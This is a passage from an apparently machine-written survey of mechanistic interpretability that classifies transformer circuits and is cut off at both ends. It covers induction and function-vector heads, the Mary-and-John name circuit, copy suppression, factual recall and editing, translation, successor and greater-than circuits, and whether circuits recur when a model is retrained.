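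The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Some heads may also perform both functions, though ablating only the function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy.

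*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three models: a baseline, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers. The last two relied more on induction heads than the baseline did. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) discouraged copying during training by leaving selected positions out of the loss. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%, but the model still learned more abstract in-context tasks.

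The evidence now favours function-vector heads for few-shot tasks in all but the smallest of these models, and induction heads for literal repetition. But function-vector heads may not all play the same role. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some write the task and others cancel it.

### The Mary-and-John circuit, role by role

Induction heads also form part of a larger circuit, the one that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small. The task's formal name is indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces only what one head sends to chosen later components. They found 26 heads in seven roles:

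| Role | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals where "John" first appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Sends a similar signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
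| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are ablated |

The researchers tested whether the name movers copy names in general by computing what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the name was among the five most suppressed tokens 98% of the time.

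S-inhibition heads signal which name was repeated and where it first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect and comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position that these heads signalled did at least 88% as much damage as changing the S-inhibition heads' own output. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these induction heads attend to the usual place, but the circuit uses their output to signal a position instead of to predict the next token.

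Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They identified the eight heads that contributed most after the ablation. Four of these closely resemble name movers even in the intact model. The other four behave differently, and two of them copy both names equally.

When the researchers ablated all other attention heads, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The MLP blocks stayed active, so this figure does not show that the circuit's 26 heads can do the task alone. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether performance changed equally. It did when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads with a given role. But a targeted search found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by as much as 87%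 of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out part of the mechanism.

### Inputs on which the published circuit fails

If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, this happened 0.4% of the time.

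*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on prompts that repeat both names, made by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. A circuit that simply discards repeated names should have no way to choose between them. This one did suspiciously well, with a logit difference 1.29 times the model's, and 2.59 times when a third "Mary" was added.

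The cause is the ablation procedure. The published circuit has paths into its duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". Ablating everything else cuts off those heads' input from the second "Mary", so they detect only "John" as repeated. Nainani and colleagues restored the ten matching connections from the second "Mary" without adding any heads, and faithfulness was then 0.77. On these prompts, the 26 heads and their roles carry over, but the list of connections is incomplete.

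The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's errors on ordinary prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found 884 prompts out of 100,000 on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. The published circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors, choosing the right name on the rest. Under the same ablation, circuits from three automated methods matched 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors, even though those methods try to reproduce all of the model's predictions.

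Zhang and colleagues then added 63 outputs to the published circuit, each from one head at one position. On fresh prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 120 of them, the changed signal from the existing S-inhibition heads was enough to produce the wrong name.

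That signal depends partly on the object in the sentence. Substituting information from a prompt with "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone", corrected 107 of the 137 errors. The rule "output the name that is not repeated" doesn't explain why the object should matter. The roles still seem right as a description of the main mechanism, but the components in those roles receive inputs that the published circuit omits.

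### Copy suppression

The negative name movers are puzzling because they make the right answer less likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, by studying it on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

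The head's weights fit this account. When the head attends to a token, that same token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. In an idealised calculation where the model is predicting a single token, the head's highest attention score went to that same token in the context for 95.7% of tokens.

To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they ablated everything it does except copy suppression. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect completely:

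effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole effect ablated)

D is the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The result was 76.9%, which is unusually high for one head across general text. We can't tell from this result exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

Copy suppression explains the behavior of the negative name movers. The name movers promote "Mary", which is already in the context, so the negative heads attend to it and lower its logit. Ablating the name movers should leave less to suppress, and the negative heads do then lower the logit of "Mary" by less. This accounts for 39% of the model's recovery from the ablation. Backup heads instead attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit.

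The same explanation probably applies to anti-induction heads, which find the token that followed the current token last time and lower its logit. The layer-10 head ranked highest for both this behaviour and suppression on the Mary-and-John task. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) likewise cites evidence that the head suppresses copying in general, not just the copying of false statements.

When McDougall and colleagues applied their attention test to GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most were among the model's three most negative heads on the Mary-and-John task. They saw weaker signs of such heads in Pythia models. It is uncertain why these heads form. The one in layer 10 of GPT-2 small makes that model less overconfident, but that could be a side effect.

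The term "copy suppression" may cover more than one mechanism. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found heads that suppress copied tokens in a small transformer trained to sort lists. These heads work in parallel with the copying head and cannot read its output, so they cannot be reacting to its prediction.

### Retrieval from long contexts

Long documents require a model to find the passage that answers a question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides an unrelated sentence in a long text and asks about it. They counted a head as copying a token if its strongest attention was on that token in the hidden sentence just as the model produced it. The retrieval score is

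retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies / tokens in the hidden sentence

A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. About 3–6% of heads in each model qualified. The models came from four families: Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Mistral (including the larger Mixtral 8×7B), Yi (6B and 34B) and Qwen1.5 (14B). Masking the top 50 retrieval heads brought every tested model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. Masking retrieval heads also hurt a Mistral model's step-by-step reasoning, which has to refer back to details of the question.

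Further training left the pattern of scores largely unchanged, with correlations above 0.8 between base models and their variants. Correlations between model families were below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in training. But heads are numbered arbitrarily, so we would expect a low correlation even if two families had equivalent heads.

The share of retrieval heads is less informative than it looks, partly because it depends on the total number of heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that models with fewer but wider heads had about the same number of retrieval heads, so their share was higher. The score used to identify retrieval heads also counts only exact copying. It may miss heads that find a passage so that the model can paraphrase it or reason about it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context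 Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

### Which are types and which are variants

The two wirings for induction are best treated as variants of one type. Both take "A B ... A" and return B, and they differ only in whether an earlier head records a token or a position. Looser matching, as with the months and colours, is plausibly another variant, but nobody has traced it through the weights.

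Copying whole concepts probably deserves a separate entry from copying tokens, because the heads copy different information, even if they select it in a similar way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identified heads that copy concepts spanning several tokens, and *From Copying to Composition* (2026) summarises the result as separate routes for tokens and concepts.

Previous-token and duplicate-token heads are roles, because neither produces an answer on its own. The Mary-and-John circuit is a separate type from induction, although both end in copying. It selects a name by ruling out the repeated one and contains induction heads as parts. Its name movers and the backups that resemble them are variants of one role.

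Copy suppression is also a separate type because it responds to the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. It includes negative name movers and, at least in GPT-2 small, anti-induction heads. The list-sorting heads have a similar effect but a different trigger, so they need their own entry for now.

Retrieval heads are the hardest to classify. Wu and colleagues distinguish them from induction heads on the grounds that retrieval heads select information relevant to the question, but the score used to identify them can't confirm this. An ordinary induction head could also score highly by copying the rest of the hidden sentence once the model has produced its first words. A better test would score only the first copied token, where there is no repeated prefix to match. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to use "retrieval head" as the name of a behaviour than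 as the name of a separate type of head.

Function-vector heads are a separate type from induction heads because they carry a task instead of a token, and ablating them has different effects. But the boundary is not sharp. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Yang and colleagues (2025) call function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a circuit for addition problems whose answers are all one too high. Its structure resembles the induction circuit's, but its heads write the operation "add one" instead of a token from the prompt. A taxonomy could record this as the same wiring pattern performing a different operation.

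## Circuits that recall facts, translate and apply other learned relations

A model cannot complete the sentence "Beats Music is owned by" by copying from the prompt, because the answer, "Apple", does not appear there. It has to use something it learned in training, as it does when it translates a word or names the month after March. In each case, the model applies a relation, such as "owner of", "French for" or "next after", to something in the context. The circuits apply these relations in different places and in different ways, which is a reason not to classify them all as one type.

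### How a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. For the Beats Music prompt, the noise would stop the model from predicting "Apple". They would then restore one clean activation and measure how much of the probability of "Apple" comes back.

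Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention heads in higher layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

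The last token of the subject is a slightly odd place for this. Each position receives information only from earlier ones, so at "Music" the model has not yet read "is owned by" and cannot know which property it will need. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied what happens there in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They proposed three stages:

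1. Early MLP blocks enrich the vector at "Music" with many properties of the company.
2. Attention heads bring information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched vector.

To test for enrichment, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into a score for every word in the vocabulary and took the top 50. In the later layers, almost half of these words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP blocks reduced the share of matching words by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

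To study the other two stages, they blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They therefore concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before the answer is extracted.

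In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer had the model's answer as its top word on 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched vector, so the heads were doing more than passing it on. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already mapped the subject to the answer. Part of the knowledge therefore seems to be in attention heads, not only in MLP blocks. This agrees with Elhelo and Geva, who found country-to-capital heads in the weights of Pythia 12B.

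Converting a hidden vector into words shows only roughly what it contains, especially in early layers. Blocking attention cannot stop information that has already moved through other positions. The three stages are still well supported, because different methods identify the same positions and roughly the same order.

### Several partial answers that add up

In the three-stage account, the relation works like a search query that selects one property of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found something less selective in Pythia-2.8b. They measured how much each attention head directly raised the logit of the answer, and separated what it took from the subject from what it took from the words for the relation. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they distinguish four contributions:

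| Component | Reads mainly from | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "country of" | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both kinds of word |
| MLP blocks at the last position | The vector there | Many countries |

Only "Italy" receives support from both sides, so it gets the highest score even though some of these components would not rank it first on their own. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has to recognise multiples of six. It could memorise them, or it could add 1 for an even number, add 1 for a multiple of three, and subtract 1.5 in every case, so that only multiples of six score above zero.

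The best evidence that the contributions are separate is that subject heads can promote attributes of the subject that don't fit the relation. For example, one of them promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote much the same list of countries or cities whatever the subject is, and patching the most important ones did not reduce performance on average.

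This does not rule out a search query of the kind Geva and colleagues describe, because the relation can still affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues measured only direct effects on the output, using a small set of handwritten prompts. Their early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. For now, the additive account is best treated as a refinement of the last stage, which is how *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it.

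Both accounts may help explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". A circuit that enriches A and then extracts B gives the model no way to retrieve A from B.

Earlier work had found redundancy in factual recall at the final token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also reports it in the layers that process the subject's tokens. The paper argues that models have several functionally equivalent mechanisms for a task instead of a single circuit. If so, a catalogue entry that lists particular layers for recall will be too narrow.

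### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts in the model. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k represents the subject, and the researchers search for a value v that makes the model produce the new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They then replace W with

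Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the other keys that the block usually receives, so that the edit changes the block's outputs for them as little as possible. On one standard test with GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the answer in 99.8% of cases, which seemed to confirm that the middle MLP blocks store facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where causal tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J can recall and edited each one at several layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results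 raised this only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% needs some care because much of the variation probably comes from the last layer, since edits scored above 96% on average at every other layer tested. But the near-zero correlations within layers do not depend on this, and Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets. Even when they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the tracing results did.

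Causal tracing could still be right about where recall happens, because an edit can add a strong new signal that overrides the old fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact. But the result undermines the use of successful edits as evidence for a circuit's location, so an edit should not count as one of the causal tests in a taxonomy entry.

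### Translating a word

To translate, a model has to use a word in the context to produce a different word. When a model reads a translation, the cross-language head that Olsson and colleagues found attends to the word in the original whose translation should come next. They observed this in attention patterns but did not ablate the head to test whether translation depends on it.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* provides the causal evidence. It separates heads that copy a single token from heads that copy a whole word or name, which it calls concept induction heads. The test uses words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt has some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". The researchers corrupt the prompt by replacing the whole first half with different tokens, then restore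 one head's original output at the position just before the second "w" and measure the probability of "ax". The next token at that position is "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" is probably carrying the whole word rather than only the next token.

Among all the heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, those that scored highest as concept heads were mostly different from those that scored highest as token heads. Concept heads tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models also build the enriched vector used in factual recall.

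The researchers then gave the models ten words followed by the start of a parallel list, such as the English translations, and ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind. In Llama 2 7B, ablating concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not copying. Ablating token heads damaged the copying of nonsense but not translation. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because both kinds of head can copy them. The results were similar in the other models, except that ablating token heads had less clear effects in Pythia. The separation between the two kinds of head was also weaker for single-token words.

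With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase sentences it should have copied. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

In another experiment, researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had supplied the meaning while something else in the model determined the language.

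Function-vector heads help set the output language. When researchers moved these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the original meaning but answered in English. Concept heads and function-vector heads partly overlap, since in both Llama models the best concept head was also the best function-vector head. Still, translation seems to need both the word to translate and a signal for the target language.

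### The task as a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced function vectors and found that they work for many relations besides translation. To find the right heads, they used the test with shuffled examples that Yin and Steinhardt later adopted. They then added the outputs of the best heads together:

v = Σ āₕ

Here āₕ is the average output of head h over prompts that demonstrate the task, and the sum runs over the heads with the largest effect across all tasks. Ten heads were enough in GPT-J, while the researchers used 100 in Llama 2 70B.

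To test v, they added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts that gave a word but no examples or instructions. The six main tasks were giving antonyms, capitalizing words, naming capital cities, translating English to French, forming past tenses and forming plurals. They tested only words for which the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

| Model | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
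|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After text of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. On 34 other tasks, with no examples in the prompt, average accuracy with a function vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

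A function vector appears to trigger computations in the layers that follow it rather than carry out the task itself, since adding it in the late layers had little effect. Todd and colleagues also found that a vector often encodes the kind of words the task should produce, but that a vector rebuilt from those words alone was not enough to trigger the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) likewise found that function vectors can steer newer models to the right answer even when reading intermediate activations as words rarely gives that answer. For finding the first letter of a word in a Gemma 2 model, steering had a success rate of 1.00, while reading the activations gave the right answer only 8% of the time. Steering success varied by task and model. For capital cities it was 1.00 in the Gemma model and 0.48 in Mistral, while for English to Spanish it was 0.92 in both.

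*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) supports the idea that models reuse the same heads for many language pairs. It located translation heads in layers 13–14 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 15–20 of Aya, a multilingual model, and found that the top heads were largely the same across language pairs. The ten strongest heads had 5.2 times as much effect on translation as on a control task in Llama, and 4.3 times as much in Aya.

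Steering these heads does not necessarily improve translation. *Translation Heads* (2026) cites an earlier attempt in which task vectors made models answer in the wrong language less often but did not improve translation quality. This result would make sense if the vector mainly specifies the target language and other components supply the meaning.

Other heads may combine retrieval with a change of language. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) hides a sentence in a long English text and asks for the answer in another language. It calls the heads this test identifies "retrieval-transition heads." They would need a separate entry from retrieval heads that copy exact tokens, at least until someone shows that both kinds select the hidden sentence in the same way.

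### Features that several languages share

Anthropic's attribution graphs show a similar division at the level of features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs shared features for the meaning "small" and the operation "opposite", which led to a feature for "large". Other features, specific to one language, tracked the language of the prompt and helped turn "large" into the right word.

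The researchers changed each part separately, replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the features for "small" with features for "hot", or the features for one language with those for another. In each case the answer changed accordingly, even when the replacement features for the meaning or the operation came from a prompt in a different language. But the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words, so English was to some extent the default.

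This matches the experiments on concept heads and function-vector heads quite well, although the methods and models differ. In both cases, researchers could change the meaning and the language independently. But the graphs do not show which heads moved the features, so it is uncertain whether Claude uses heads with the same roles.

*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masked attention heads one after another and found that some mattered mainly for English, some mainly for Hindi, and some for both.

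Subject-verb agreement is a simpler example of sharing between languages. After "The executives that embarrassed the manager", for example, the verb must be "have", not "has". In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced how Gemma 2B chooses the verb in English and Spanish. They patched activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and the same attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages.

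This head writes the subject's number along a single direction in the residual stream. Neurons in the following MLP blocks read it and promote the matching verb forms. One neuron in layer 13 promotes plurals such as "are" when its activation is positive and singulars such as "is" when it is negative.

For the causal test, they found this direction using only English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. This made singular predictions plural, and subtracting the direction made plural predictions singular. The other likely words stayed mostly the same, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the model.

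The circuits differed in that the MLP block in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish, partly through neurons specific to languages other than English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in Gemma 7B and in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the model's preference for the right Spanish verb but reversed it completely only for plural subjects. English and Spanish mark number in similar ways, so the result may not extend to languages that are less alike.

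### The next item in a sequence

After "Monday", "March" or "7", a model often has to produce the next item. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified heads that do this for days, months, letters, numbers and ordinal words. They can read the operation from the weights, much as MAPS does, except that the calculation includes the model's first MLP block:

token → embedding → first MLP block → successor head → logits

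A head passes the test for "Monday" if it promotes "Tuesday" more than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The evidence suggests that a head does this using a more general representation, rather than by memorising each pair separately. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP block for sequence tokens, and found features that correspond to the last digit of an item's position. One of them is active for "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". A simple classifier trained only on numerals also identified this digit correctly for 94 of 102 items from other kinds of sequence.

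The researchers used these features to edit the head's input. For example, subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 should make the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the original, the edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20–29 and 53% for months. They were much less successful when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards later items. They did not work for days or letters, so the last-digit features are only part of the mechanism.

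The researchers also separated an item's position from the sequence it belongs to. Combining the position of the Roman numeral "III" with the sequence of "Monday" gave "Wednesday", although Roman numerals were not in the data they used to learn the separation. But the successor head did not always produce the right next item from recombined vectors.

The head also does other things in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues ablated its direct effect on 128 random passages from the training data. Where this increased the model's loss, only 38.2% of the increase came from predicting the next item in a sequence. Some of the rest came from predicting a later item that was not the next one, or from completing acronyms such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The head therefore needs several labels, even though succession is a clear operation with its own test.

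### Greater than

In the Greater-Than task, any later year is correct, not just the next one. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced the circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, and Conmy and colleagues later used it to test automated circuit discovery. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", seven attention heads in layers 5–9 attend to "32" and bring it to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 8–11 then do most of the comparison. Blocks 9 and 10 promote the endings above 32, and block 11 promotes roughly the next fifty years. Block 8 affects the output mostly through the later blocks.

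Many neurons together perform the comparison. Each neuron in block 10 promotes or suppresses its own set of years by an amount that depends on the starting year. When the researchers added up the effects of the ten most important of the block's 3,072 neurons, the result was a rough version of "greater than". This resembles the collection of simple heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues later found for arithmetic.

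To test the circuit causally, Hanna and colleagues gave it the normal prompt and gave the rest of the model the corrupted one, in which the starting year ends in "01". The circuit scored 72.7% on the task's usual metric, compared with 81.7% for the full model. When they reversed the inputs, so that only the circuit received "01", the score fell to −36.6%.

The same circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP block and two heads raised recovery to 90.3%.

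GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it gives the wrong answer. When the prompt is about something that *ended* in 1732 and started in "17", the model should predict an earlier year, but it still predicts a later one. For "1732 is smaller than 17", the circuit would give a good answer, but the model does not use it and repeats "32".

Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether the MLP blocks calculate with numbers or look up which years come later. The vectors for different years are arranged in order, as one might expect if the blocks calculate. But removing the linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. The model's failure on "smaller than" also suggests it has not learned a general method for comparing numbers.

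### One type or several

Function vectors are the best argument for classifying these circuits as a single type. A small set of attention heads can cause a model to name a capital, translate a word or give a past tense, and researchers can extract the function vectors for all these tasks by one method. Ablating these heads also impairs many tasks that require more than literal copying. Models therefore seem to have a common way to specify which relation to apply.

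This does not mean that they have a common way to apply it. The main parts of the circuits are arranged differently:

| Circuit | What prepares or carries the input | What applies the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | MLP blocks at the subject | Mostly later attention heads, with help from MLP blocks |
| Succession | The first MLP block | A successor head |
| Word translation | Concept induction heads | Later layers, after function-vector heads have signalled the language |
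| Verb agreement | A head that signals the subject's number | MLP neurons |
| Greater-than | Attention heads that bring the year | Late MLP blocks |

In factual recall and succession, an MLP block prepares the input and an attention head then maps it to the answer. In verb agreement, Greater-Than and arithmetic, attention brings in the input and MLP blocks then select the answer. Word translation doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because researchers have traced the signals for meaning and language in more detail than the step that turns them into a word.

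Circuits with the same arrangement may represent their relations differently. A model has to learn each company's owner separately, because the owner of Beats Music gives no clue to who owns another company. A succession circuit can reuse one representation of position across numbers, months and ordinal words. Greater-Than differs from both tasks because it has many correct answers.

Some of the apparent similarities are too general to settle whether circuits recur. The circuits for recall, Greater-Than and arithmetic all add up contributions to produce an answer, but the residual stream makes this easy for almost any circuit. Several circuits also work better in one direction than the other, which could reflect how often each direction appears in the training text.

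I would therefore list "apply a learned relation" as a parent category, with recall, translation, succession and comparison as separate types below it. I would place verb agreement near this category but outside it, because it selects a grammatical form instead of a related item. I would record function-vector heads as a role that several of these types can share. This arrangement would need to change if the components that apply one relation also applied the others. Researchers could test this by supplying the function vector for each task, ablating the later components that matter for one of them, and checking whether the other tasks fail too.

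## Do circuits recur when the same model is trained again?

The circuits in the last two sections come mostly from single training runs. GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentence by suppressing the repeated name, but another GPT-2 small trained from a different random start might do it another way. Retraining a model with a new random seed is the cleanest test of recurrence because only the seed differs. The seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the training text. Retraining also gives a rough upper limit on recurrence, since a circuit that doesn't reappear with a new seed is unlikely to reappear in a model of a different size or architecture.

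### Matching the parts of two refits

Two refits could compute exactly the same thing and still look unrelated. The numbering of the heads and the orientation of the residual stream are arbitrary, and MLP blocks add further freedom. We can swap two neurons if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. In networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, we can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Comparing two refits weight by weight would mostly pick up these arbitrary differences, so researchers first match the models in one of several ways:

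| Method | What it does | Difference it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | Pairs each head or neuron with the most similar one in the other model | Order of the units |
| One-to-one matching | Does the same, but uses each unit only once | Order of the units |
| Procrustes rotation | Finds the rotation that brings one model's activations closest to the other's | Orientation of the residual stream |
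| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Compares which inputs each model represents as similar | Orientation and overall scale |

Scores from all four need a baseline.

### Toy networks that combine rearrangements

Chughtai and colleagues made the most complete comparison of retrained models, using small networks trained on group operations. They trained two architectures on each of seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. For one group, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, they trained the simpler architecture 50 times. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

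In their account, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. A scheme for assigning such matrices is called a representation, and this group has six basic ones that a network could use. The simplest, "sign", assigns a single number, +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, so it can only narrow the answer down to half of the 120 candidates. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer by itself.

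Each representation has its own circuit, and a network can contain any combination of them. The 50 retrained networks most often learned two representations, typically sign and standard. Some learned more, but none learned the largest representation, which needs 6 × 6 matrices. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, even though the transformers had more parameters.

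In clock arithmetic, every choice is equally good, so something arbitrary has to determine which one is learned. Here the choices differ in quality. Which circuits form depends on the seed, but some are much more likely to form than others, and these are not always the better ones. The refits learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size that performs better for the same total weight.

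### A dispute over the algorithm

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded that it had learned a different algorithm. Almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. A typical neuron adds a number that depends on the first rearrangement to one that depends on the second. The two cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts a certain object in a certain position, so an active neuron rules that placement out. The neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, and other neurons have to cover those cases. For five objects, 25 such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any of the 120 answers.

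One team had interpreted the circuit as matrix multiplication, and the other had interpreted it as a process of elimination. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is incredibly difficult to be confident about an interpretation, even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of a representation shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and the circuit gives a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y the score

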